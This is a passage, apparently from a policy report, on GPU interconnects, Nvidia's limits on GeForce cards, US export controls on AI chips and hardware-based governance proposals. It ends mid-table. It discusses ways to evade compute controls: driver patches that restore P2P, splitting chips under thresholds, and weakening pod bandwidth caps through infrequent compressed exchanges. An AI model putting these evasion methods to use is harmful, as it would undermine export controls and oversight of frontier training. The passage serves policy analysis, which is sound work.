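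The case is less certain for GPUDirect RDMA, which gives a network card the same access to GPU memory. Of its graphics cards and data-center accelerators, Nvidia documents the feature only for the Tesla and Quadro lines. Replies in two forum threads, *GPUDirect RDMA with Geforce GTX 10xx?* and *Is GPU Direct RDMA supported on newly released RTX 30 Series?*, confirm that two generations of GeForce cards lacked it.

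The driver is probably the cause here too. According to Nvidia's developer guide, a network card uses the same kind of window, and its software must first get the physical addresses of the GPU's memory from Nvidia's driver. A GPU that accepts writes from another GPU through its window should also accept them from a network card, provided the driver supplies the addresses.

Window size was also once a hardware obstacle. In Nvidia's Kepler generation, launched in 2012, the smallest windows were 256 MB, of which the GPU reserved 32 MB, while some Tesla cards had windows of 16 GB or more. The RTX 5090 supports Resizable BAR, which can extend the window to all of the card's memory.

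Even with P2P restored, PCIe is a poor substitute for NVLink. In the earlier example of tensor parallelism on a GPT-2-sized model, each GPU had to send about 88 MB every 1.5 milliseconds. PCIe would take 1.4 milliseconds to send that much data, nearly the whole interval, while a B200's NVLink would take about 0.1 milliseconds.

### Why GeForce lost NVLink

Some GeForce cards used to have NVLink, from the Turing generation of 2018 through the RTX 3090 and 3090 Ti. Tom's Hardware's *Gigabyte's RTX 4090 has Traces of NVLink* calls it surprising that a link designed for scientific computing ever reached consumer cards. On the 3090 and 3090 Ti, a bridge between two cards carried about 56 GB/s in each direction, less than a fifth of the 300 GB/s of an A100 from the same generation. The bridge could join only two cards, so even with these cards nobody could build an eight-GPU NVLink server.

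When Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 in September 2022, Huang told reporters that the company had removed NVLink to use its area of the chip for AI processing, according to Windows Central's *Nvidia kills off NVLink on RTX 4090*. TechPowerUp's *Jensen Confirms* (2022) adds that he presented P2P over PCIe Gen 5 as a replacement.

His point about chip area is plausible. According to Tom's Hardware, the RTX 4090's chip has no NVLink, so Nvidia did free the space. Nvidia also dropped NVLink from the RTX 6000 Ada, the professional card of that generation, and users complained about it in *RTX A6000 ADA*, a thread on the company's forum. Nvidia therefore probably did not remove the link only to protect its workstation cards from competition with GeForce. But the change left buyers who wanted NVLink with only data-center accelerators, which cost far more.

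Huang's argument that PCIe could replace NVLink did not hold for the RTX 4090. The card doesn't support fifth-generation PCIe, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA kills NVLink support for Ada Lovelace, a silent death for SLI* points out, and Nvidia later confirmed that it also lacks P2P, the direct transfer of data between cards. The RTX 5090 does have fifth-generation PCIe, which is slightly faster than the old NVLink bridge, so PCIe could replace NVLink today if Nvidia's driver allowed P2P.

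### A clause in the licence

Nvidia also restricts the use of GeForce cards by contract. The Register (2018) reported that the company had added a clause to its GeForce licence banning "datacenter deployment" except for blockchain processing, which cryptocurrency miners do. Nvidia's current licence, dated February 2025, keeps the ban without the exception. It also limits GeForce software to cards that the user owns and forbids users from bypassing technical limits in the software.

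Nvidia's data-center ban for GeForce applies to the driver, not the card. An older Nvidia licence states that it doesn't cover the sale of the hardware. A company may therefore install GeForce cards in a data center, but running them there with Nvidia's driver breaches the licence and ends its right to use the software. The clause is also vague. According to *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of the cloud company Lambda, Nvidia never defined "datacenter", and a small rack in an office probably wouldn't count.

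It is also unclear whether the P2P patch breaks the current licence, which lets users modify any part of the driver that Nvidia delivers as source code but forbids them to bypass technical limits.

Nvidia said it banned the use of GeForce cards in data centers because it hadn't built them for that purpose. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* reports this alongside a common suspicion that the company wanted to make customers buy its similar but more expensive Tesla products. The engineering argument has some merit, because a gaming card relies on its own fans and needs free space around it (Nvidia asks RTX 5090 buyers to leave three expansion slots clear), whereas servers pack cards tightly and cool them with a strong flow of air from front to back.

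But some manufacturers addressed the cooling problem by selling the RTX 3090 with a blower, a fan that pushes hot air out of the back of the case, and server builders began to buy these cards instead of professional ones. Tom's Hardware reports that the blower versions soon disappeared from the market, which fits the commercial explanation but doesn't prove that Nvidia was responsible. The original exception for blockchain is also hard to reconcile with a concern about heavy use, since miners run their cards day and night.

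### Two prices for similar chips

Sellers have a commercial reason to keep data-center chips and consumer cards different, because companies will pay much more for a GPU than gamers will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 gamers would each pay up to $2,000 for a card and 100 companies would each pay up to $8,000. If the seller charges everyone $2,000, it takes in $2.2 million. If it charges everyone $8,000, only the companies buy and it takes in $0.8 million. Charging each group its own price brings in $2.8 million.

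Selling companies separate data-center chips only works if they can't use gaming cards instead. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* explains that Nvidia used to deter business buyers from GeForce, its gaming line, by limiting the cards' performance on business workloads. It could, for example, slow the high-precision arithmetic that scientists need and games don't. As workloads changed, Nvidia could no longer do this without slowing consumer programs too, so it needed limits that gamers wouldn't notice.

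Few gamers want to connect several GPUs or put them in a data center, so they hardly notice the blocks on P2P and GPUDirect RDMA or the licence clause on data-center use. They also have little use for 96 GB of memory, but an AI developer may be unable to load a model without it. This makes the RTX PRO 6000 attractive to AI developers even though its chip is only slightly faster.

Tom's Hardware compares the RTX 4090, which cost $1,599 at launch, with the professional RTX 6000 Ada, which cost $6,800, and observes that the cheaper card could beat the other at professional work. The RTX 6000 Ada cost more than four times as much, but part of the difference paid for twice the memory and for professional support, so not all of it was a charge for features that Nvidia had switched off.

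### Desktop computers with RDMA

RDMA is now available on desktop computers. Nvidia's DGX Spark is a small computer with a 240 W power supply and 128 GB of memory that its CPU and GPU share. Nvidia lists it with a 200 Gbit/s ConnectX-7 network card, from the same family that many H100 servers use. Nvidia's *Connect Multiple DGX Spark through a Switch* shows owners how to connect four of them.

The ConnectX-7 network card in the DGX Spark can come close to its rated speed. The review site ServeTheHome, quoted in the forum thread *ConnectX-7 NIC in DGX Spark*, reached 185 to 190 Gbit/s between two machines with RoCE. It had to configure the connections carefully, because a mistake at either end cut the speed in half.

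An analyst who checked only for GPUDirect RDMA would rank the DGX Spark below an ordinary workstation card. *CUDA*, a page of NVIDIA's manual for the computer, states that the DGX Spark doesn't support the feature because the network card can't reliably access memory that a program has allocated for the GPU. NVIDIA advises programmers to put the data they want to send in memory allocated through the CPU and use ordinary RDMA from there. The disadvantage is small because the GPU can use that memory too, and the data never have to cross PCIe from separate GPU memory into main memory.

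The DGX Spark, a desktop machine, has more network bandwidth relative to its computing power than a B200 does. It has 200 Gbit/s for at most one petaflop (a quadrillion operations per second) of 4-bit arithmetic, whereas each GPU in Nvidia's standard B200 server has 400 Gbit/s for about 18 petaflops. A rule that flagged equipment by its ratio of network speed to computing power would therefore flag the DGX Spark before the B200. The DGX Spark's weakness is its memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s, which is less than a sixth of the RTX 5090's.

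Apple added RDMA to Macs with Thunderbolt 5 ports in macOS 26.2, late in 2025. Apple's *TN3205*, a technical note for programmers, shows that the feature is more limited than RDMA in a data center. The receiving program has to specify in advance where incoming data should go, and one Mac can't write into another's memory without this step. The feature still places data directly in the program's memory, which avoids most of the copying that makes TCP/IP slow.

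The more serious limit is the number of machines. Each cable joins two Macs, at 80 Gbit/s in Apple's example, and the system can't route data through one Mac to another. Connecting each of *n* Macs to all the others takes *n* − 1 ports per machine and

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

cables. Four Macs need three ports each and six cables. A Mac Studio has at most six Thunderbolt 5 ports, so the largest fully connected group is seven machines with 21 cables. Larger groups have to form a ring or another sparse layout, in which the application itself passes data along. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* explains that this chaining severely limits the size of a cluster, because there is no Thunderbolt 5 switch to join the machines and every extra hop adds delay.

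Small Mac clusters are useful for inference with very large models. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, the developer Jeff Geerling (2025) describes testing a cluster that Apple had lent him. It had 1.5 TB of memory in total and cost just under $40,000, about the top of Huang's price range for a single Blackwell accelerator. Apple (2026) now advertises Mac Studio clusters for AI and claims, based on its own tests, that four machines run inference up to three times as fast as one.

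### Where the boundary lies now

NVLink and HBM are now the clearest differences between the B200 and a consumer card, and users cannot add them by patching software or ignoring the licence. Manufacturers could still add them to consumer cards, as they have before. GeForce cards had a slow form of NVLink up to the RTX 3090 family, and AMD sold a gaming card with HBM, the Radeon VII, in 2019. An analyst should therefore check how fast the links are and how many GPUs they join, since "NVLink" alone could describe a pair of old gaming cards.

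Nvidia supports P2P over PCIe and GPUDirect RDMA on its workstation and data-center GPUs, but not on GeForce cards. A workstation card in an office can therefore have both features. The block on P2P for GeForce cards works only while the owner uses Nvidia's standard driver, so an analyst estimating what a stock of these cards could do should assume that a determined owner can remove it. It is reasonable to assume the same for GPUDirect RDMA, but the evidence is weaker.

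RDMA is weak evidence of a machine's class now that Apple and Nvidia both offer it on desktop computers. Power draw is also weak evidence, because an RTX 5090 draws nearly as much as a server card built on the same chip. The licence may keep GeForce cards out of the data centers of large companies that rely on Nvidia for supplies, but an analyst cannot use it to rule them out at a site whose owner depends less on Nvidia.

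## Why governments restrict chip-to-chip links

Nvidia limits its consumer cards mostly for commercial reasons, but governments restrict the links between chips for security reasons, and did so well before the AI boom. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, has long listed equipment that joins computers over external links faster than 2 GB per second so that they perform as one. Without this control, a buyer who couldn't import a supercomputer could try to build one from smaller machines. The list exempts ordinary network cards.

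Training frontier AI models depends on fast links among thousands of chips, whereas playing a game, rendering a film or running a small model takes one chip or a handful. A government that limits the links but not the chips' computing power should therefore make frontier training much harder with little effect on ordinary buyers.

The claim about training holds up fairly well for standard methods, as the calculation by Gherghescu and colleagues showed. US officials also held this view for years. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a law firm's summary of a January 2025 rule, describes large clusters of advanced chips as necessary for training the most advanced models.

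The claim about other uses is weaker, because climate simulations and inference with models too large for one chip also need fast links. The argument also doesn't establish which links to limit or by how much. That choice matters a great deal, as the first US rule on AI chips shows.

### The bandwidth test of 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced export controls on AI chips in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met both a performance threshold and a bandwidth threshold.

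The performance test multiplied the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. BIS later named this score total processing performance (TPP). Multiplying by the bit length means that a vendor can't usually lower the score by quoting a different precision. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, so

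312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 4,992

The bandwidth test added up the speeds, in both directions, of all a chip's connections to other chips except memory chips. The threshold was 600 GB/s, which the A100 reached through NVLink alone.

A month later Nvidia released the A800, an A100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut to 400 GB/s. The H800, an H100 with NVLink cut to the same speed, followed in 2023. PCIe added about 64 GB/s on the A800 and 126 GB/s on the H800, for totals of roughly 464 and 526 GB/s. Nvidia could sell both chips in China without a licence.

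The table lists these chips and two later ones. It gives link speeds in one direction, half of what the bandwidth test counted.

| Chip | TPP | NVLink, GB/s one way | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | US rules on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 300 | 2,039 | Licence since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 200 | 2,039 | Licence since October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 450 | 3,350 | Licence since 2022 |
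| H800 | 15,832 | 200 | 3,350 | Licence since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 450 | 4,000 | Licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 450 | 4,800 | Licence, case by case since January 2026 |

The H800's slower NVLink hurt training, but not by much. In the earlier tensor parallelism example, each GPU sends about 88 MB for every all-reduce, which takes 0.19 milliseconds at the H100's speed and 0.44 at the H800's. If the arithmetic between two all-reduces takes 1.5 milliseconds and none of the traffic overlaps with it, the H800 needs about 14% more time than the H100. The loss would be larger on a faster chip. If the arithmetic took only 0.5 milliseconds (an invented figure), the difference between the two link speeds would be about 35%. Developers can reduce the loss by relying less on tensor parallelism.

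A more basic problem was that the test mostly concerned links inside a server, even though the argument for it was about joining thousands of chips. Nvidia could comply by slowing the connections among the eight chips in each server. An H800 server could still have the same eight 400 Gbit/s network cards as an H100 server, so its owner could spread data parallelism over thousands of chips at the same speed as before. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

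### From bandwidth to arithmetic

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the bandwidth test, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needs a licence however slow its links are. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800.

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) says BIS's general reason was to keep the controls effective and durable and to close loopholes. The department believed that chips just under the old thresholds could train large models nearly as well as the chips it had restricted. The arithmetic above supports that view, at least for the H800.

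Dropping the bandwidth test created another possible loophole. A manufacturer could sell chips with a TPP just below 4,800, and the buyer could make up the difference with more of them. BIS therefore added performance density, which is

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area counts only silicon made with advanced transistors. A data-center chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.

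Suppose a designer splits a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 mm² into two equal chips. Each half has a TPP of 3,000, which is under 4,800, but its density is still 7.5, so the licence requirement still applies. To sell a data-center chip with a TPP of 3,000 outside this requirement, the designer would have to use more than 507 mm² of silicon, which makes the chip more expensive and its owner's cluster larger.

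BIS also set a category below this main one, which Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) describes as covering less powerful chips that are still suitable for training large AI systems. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping these chips to China, which gave the government a chance to object.

The new tests were harder to evade, but they weakened part of the original argument, that ordinary buyers would lose little. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second, assuming a shortcut that skips zeros. TPP excludes the shortcut, which halves the figure, and multiplies the result by 4 for the bit length, giving a score of about 6,700. That exceeds the current threshold of 4,800, although the old bandwidth test would not have restricted the card, which has no NVLink and falls far below the old limit. Nvidia sells a slower version in China, where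 some buyers have built clusters from permitted desktop chips. Gaming cards below the 4,800 threshold are still exempt from the density test, which applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centers.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around the 2023 rule. The H20's TPP was 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which BIS's lower category began for chips of its density. Staying below that threshold let Nvidia give the chip the same full-speed NVLink as the H100, and faster memory. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, whereas the earlier H800 had matched the H100's arithmetic performance but had slower links.

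This made the H20 weak for training but good for inference. With the 28 GB model from the earlier comparison of memory speeds, the H20 can produce up to 143 tokens per second for one user, compared with 120 for an H100.

Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes how BIS tightened its controls several times around the change of president in January 2025. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

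Link speed returned to US policy 18 months after BIS dropped it, in a notice to a company instead of a published threshold. Outsiders couldn't tell from the filing how much slower than an H20 a chip had to be. The reference to memory bandwidth also fits poorly with an aim of restricting only training. In July 2025, the government said it would grant licences for the H20 after all.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China. In January, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips.

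The official text, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), opens this route to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It sets no limit on NVLink, and the H200 has the same link speed as the H100. BIS relies instead on conditions for the sale. A US laboratory must test the chips, the seller must check its customers, and sales of a product to China may not exceed half of that product's US sales. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that applicants must affirm that the chips are not for military use and that military users and listed companies will not have remote access to them.

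### Access to chips abroad

All these rules applied to chips that crossed a border, but a Chinese company could instead rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as US controls on China tightened. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes BIS's earlier advice that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology.

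BIS reversed this position for AI chips in November 2026 with an interim final rule, which has legal force while the agency still collects comments. The rule's central provision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to certain data centers. A company needs the licence if it knows that the data center provides, or is expected to provide, companies from restricted countries with access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the sum of the chips' individual scores.

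The restricted countries are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary elsewhere counts as restricted if its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country.

Dividing the threshold by the H100's score gives the number of chips:

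12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s, which have the same TPP. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 would be enough. About 1,790 RTX 5090s would also be enough, even though they lack fast links, because aggregate TPP doesn't depend on how the chips in a building are connected.

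This is a small amount of computing by the standards of frontier training. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a common legal marker for the largest training runs. The threshold therefore covers a lot of fine-tuning, inference and smaller training runs. Access above the threshold requires a licence application but is not banned outright.

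#### Counting across sites

The threshold applies to one data center or to several "linked data centers", so BIS evidently expected operators to divide their chips among several buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes linked data centers as facilities with physical or digital connections that let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the linked facilities as a single pooled resource.

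Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, about half the threshold, but together they provide 12.7 million. The operator exceeds the threshold if the sites are linked, but not if they merely have the same owner.

The law firms describe linked sites differently, and the difference could decide many cases. Katten describes them as sharing resources, balancing workloads *or* replicating data, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer joins the three with "and". Cloud companies routinely copy data between distant sites to protect against failures. Under Katten's wording, that copying alone could be enough to link the sites, even if their connection is far too slow for them to train one model together. Neither firm mentions a minimum network speed.

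The operator may also have to add up the access of unrelated customers, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule doesn't clearly resolve this. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same building, each has access to 4.7 million TPP and the three together have 14.2 million. Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group.

A TPP threshold also doesn't limit the total amount of computing, because TPP measures a rate. A customer who uses 700 H100s for a year gets hundreds of times as much computing as one who uses 800 for a day, but only the second customer exceeds the threshold. BIS would need records of use over time to limit how much training a company can do.

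#### Who has to know what

The rule also covers indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight, the exporter needs a licence if it has reason to know that a data center serves an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. A supplier that cannot get enough information from the data center about its customers is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

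A change of customers after delivery can also require permission. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data center that already has its chips must get permission before it starts to provide restricted access. The equipment could look exactly the same before and after the change.

One exemption covers recommender systems, which suggest products or posts based on users' behaviour. Companies can run these systems on the same accelerators as language models, so BIS relies on a report from the supplier to tell the two apart. Katten notes that BIS's text appears to contradict the exemption elsewhere by implying that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

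BIS says part of this prohibition is not new. Its 2023 rule already required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and the agency now says this always included a remote customer who uses more than half of a data center's computing capacity. Under that reading, a Chinese company that rents all 500 H100s in a small data center falls under the older rule, although those chips total only 7.9 million TPP, while a company that rents 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a large data center falls under the new rule.

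BIS's authority to regulate a service in this way is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to do so. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists other open questions, such as how BIS will judge applications and what happens to a data center that applies in time but gets no license.

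The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Suppliers who use the exception must report each month the number, model and TPP of the chips they shipped. BIS will receive exact figures for some sites whose chip counts outsiders can only estimate.

#### When the rule took effect

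The rule was to take effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. BIS gives the publication date as November 19, 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists the rule as document 2026-23529. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* instead reported that the rule took effect immediately when BIS released the text on Monday, November 16. Data centers that already provided large-scale access to restricted companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

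### Legal definitions of a cluster

A threshold for a whole cluster requires a rule for which machines count as part of the cluster. BIS's 2022 controls used physical space, defining a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s would meet the 64-bit figure. The H20 is very slow at 64-bit arithmetic but performs about 44 teraflops at 32 bits, so about 4,500 H20s would meet the 32-bit figure. This may help explain why officials spoke of supercomputers when they restricted the H20.

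President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used network speed as one test of whether a computing cluster had to be reported to the government. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, a cluster qualified if its machines were in one data center, were "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and together had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster.

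The order didn't specify the precision of the operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 989 trillion 16-bit ones, so the threshold was either about 50,500 or about 101,000 H100s. When xAI started its Colossus site in 2024, it had a reported 100,000 H100s, almost twice the 8-bit threshold but about 1% below the 16-bit one.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a reporting rule that would have raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and excluded the speedup from skipping zeros when counting operations. It would also have dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had completed the rule.

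| Legal text | What joins machines together | Size threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS supercomputer definition, 2022 | Location within 41,600 cubic feet | 100 petaflops (64-bit) or 200 (32-bit) | 1,500 |
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Links over 100 Gbit/s in one data center | 10^20 operations per second | 50,500 or 101,000 |
| BIS reporting proposal, 2024 (never final) | Links over 300 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | 50,500 or 101,000 |
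| BIS remote-access rule, 2026 | One data center, or sites that operate together | 12 million aggregate TPP of access | 760 |

Definitions based on network speed fit the original argument best because they identify machines that can work together on one job. But any sharp threshold encourages developers to build clusters just below it. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, a 200 Gbit/s link per GPU would finish the gradient exchange in 1.4 seconds, and the developer could overlap most or all of that time with computation. A cluster with 200 Gbit/s InfiniBand could therefore train such a model well and still fall outside the 2024 proposal, however many chips it had.

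The wording also left unclear whether to measure bandwidth per link or per server. A server with eight 100 Gbit/s network cards has 800 Gbit/s in total. Its network exceeds both limits if bandwidth is measured per server, but isn't over 100 Gbit/s if it is measured per link. A definition based on total bandwidth per accelerator, or per unit of computing power, would track training capability better.

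### Closed pods and connection caps

Reporting rules depend on owners telling the truth, so some researchers have proposed building the limit into the chips. In 2023, BIS asked the public for technical ways to stop restricted chips from working together in large numbers to train powerful models.

In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND proposed a design they call a "fixed set". The manufacturer would assign each exported chip to a closed pod, and the chip would communicate at high speed only with other chips in that pod. A hospital or a software company could run models on a pod, but nobody could combine hundreds of pods into a training cluster. The researchers hoped governments could then permit sales they would otherwise block.

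In outline, such a pod might work like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a list of the pod's members in every chip.
2. When the system starts, each chip makes its neighbours prove their identity with a secret key.
3. The chip opens its fast links only to members on the list.
4. It caps the speed of all its other traffic.

Parts of this already exist. The H100, for example, contains a unique key that it can use to prove its identity to software. The cap on other traffic is harder to implement, because data can leave a GPU over PCIe and then travel through the server's CPU and network card to another pod. The GPU can't easily distinguish this traffic from ordinary exchanges with its own server, so the cap has to slow both.

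An example with invented numbers shows how a bandwidth cap could slow training without limiting inference. A pod of 64 H100s may exchange at most 1 Gbit/s with the outside world. Serving a language model at a million tokens per second, with 4 bytes per token, uses only 0.032 Gbit/s, about 3% of the cap. Training a 70-billion-parameter model across many such pods, each with a full copy, requires far more data. With 16-bit gradients, every pod has to send about 280 GB for each update, which takes 37 minutes. If the computation for each update takes 10 seconds, the pods spend more than 99% of their time waiting.

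A cap on chip-to-chip links can separate text inference from standard training very well. A pod of this kind is also too small to train a frontier model on its own. Even a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs running at 40% of its peak 16-bit rate would need more than 40 years to perform 10^26 operations.

Developers can weaken the cap's effect by departing from standard training. If the pods exchange results only once every 500 steps and compress each number to 4 bits, they send 70 GB every 5,000 seconds. This takes 560 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, so the pods spend only about 10% of their time waiting. The model may learn less from each step, and the method may not work at the largest scale, but the cap alone no longer rules out training across pods.

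Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, causes a similar problem. Separate pods can generate the attempts and send back only text, while a central cluster updates the model. Sending all 140 GB of new parameters to a pod would take about 19 minutes, so some attempts would come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which would be inconvenient but would not prevent training.

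Lowering the cap would make both methods harder, but it would also hurt legitimate users. At 1 Gbit/s, loading the same model already takes 19 minutes, and 200 people watching generated video at 5 Mbit/s each would use the whole allowance. Large mixture-of-experts models run best across dozens of chips with fast links, so a pod small enough to be of little use for training would also serve them poorly. Owners would also need a way to replace broken chips, and an attacker could try to imitate any procedure that lets a new chip join a pod.

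The owner of an exported pod has physical access to the hardware and may have years to try to break any lock on it. In 2021 Nvidia began limiting how fast some GeForce cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model. By 2022 miners had software that defeated it on others. A lock built into the silicon with protected keys should be much stronger, but it would apply only to future chips, not to those already abroad.

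Nvidia has publicly opposed building remote "kill switches" into its chips, arguing that attackers could exploit them. This objection applies less directly to a fixed pod, which needs no remote control, but a flaw in the locking mechanism could still disable a customer's machines. Customers may also doubt that a lock does only what the seller claims. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any.

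Chinese buyers can increasingly choose a domestic system instead of a locked pod. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has a TPP of about 4.8 million, nearly five times that of 64 H100s, and buyers can connect it to others without a cap. To compete, a locked pod would therefore need much better chips or a much lower price, and better chips would make each pod more useful for training that needs little communication.

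## Training on desktop chips or across distant sites

Much of the reasoning so far assumes that training a large model requires data-center accelerators on a fast local network. If developers can train well on desktop cards, or on chips hundreds of kilometres apart, the absence of NVLink and InfiniBand at a site is weaker evidence that it isn't used for training. US export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to try these methods. Google has tried training across sites to use chips in several regions at once, and smaller groups have tried these methods because they can't afford a large cluster.

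### Desktop cards in China

The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card that Nvidia unveiled in September 2026 and can sell in China under US export rules. In December, the technology outlet The Information reported that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had connected large numbers of these cards and found in early tests that the connected cards can pretrain small AI models. Pretraining is the first stage of training and takes the most computing power. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*, which relays the report, says Chinese companies had ordered more than 10 million cards, while Nvidia plans to make 6 million over the next one to two years. At the expected price of about $11,000 each, those 6 million would cost about $66 billion. Nvidia was developing a rack for 256 of the cards but has paused the work until the US and Chinese governments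 give more guidance.

An earlier Reuters report, published in October as The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, instead cites three sources who said Chinese companies wanted the cards primarily for inference. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. Orders are therefore a poor guide to how many cards will end up in clusters, especially since buyers who expect a fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more. Beijing could also block the purchases. Diena.lt's *Kinija imasi veiksmų prieš JAV technologijų gigantę* reports that a Chinese regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others in September 2025 to stop testing a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders.

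The card's specifications help explain why the tests involved small models. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* lists 84 GB of GDDR7 memory and the same number of arithmetic units as the RTX 5090. At 16 bytes per parameter, 84 GB holds the training state of a model with about 5 billion parameters, with no room left for activations. Developers have to split larger models across several cards.

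Nvidia's other workstation cards of this generation have no NVLink, so the RTX PRO 5500 presumably has to use PCIe, at about 63 GB/s in each direction. That is a seventh of the H100's NVLink speed. But the card is also much slower at arithmetic. To stay under the export threshold of 4,800 TPP, Nvidia must limit it to about 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 30% of the H100's rate. The fair comparison is link speed per trillion operations per second:

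RTX PRO 5500: 63 ÷ 300 = 0.21 GB/s

H800: 200 ÷ 989 = 0.20 GB/s

On paper, the desktop card has about as much link bandwidth relative to its computing speed as the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3. In practice the ratio is probably worse, because the PCIe connection that links the cards also has to carry traffic to the network card. A developer would also need more than three times as many desktop cards to reach the same total computing speed, and so more servers, cables and switches.

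The price suggests that these buyers have few alternatives. Each card costs $11,000 and provides at most 0.3 H100e, so they would pay about $36,000 per H100e, two to three times what a B200 costs per H100e at the prices Huang gave. All 6 million cards together would provide at most 1.8 million H100e.

The Information's report is thin evidence, because it describes early tests and gives no size for a "small" model. Even so, the report makes it unsafe to assume that a warehouse of workstation cards is only for graphics or inference. The companies still had to connect the cards, so the report gives no reason to think that they trained without a network between servers.

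### DeepSeek's cheaper cluster

DeepSeek had already built a large training cluster with unusually few links. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company and its sister firm, the hedge fund High-Flyer, used 10,000 A100 PCIe cards. These are data-center accelerators, but DeepSeek connected them much like desktop cards. Each server had eight GPUs, one 200 Gbit/s InfiniBand card and, at first, no NVLink. Nvidia's standard A100 server, the DGX, has nine such network cards and NVLink among all eight GPUs.

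The designers compared their cluster with one made of DGX servers. The costs are in relative units.

| | DeepSeek's cluster | DGX cluster |
|---|---|---|
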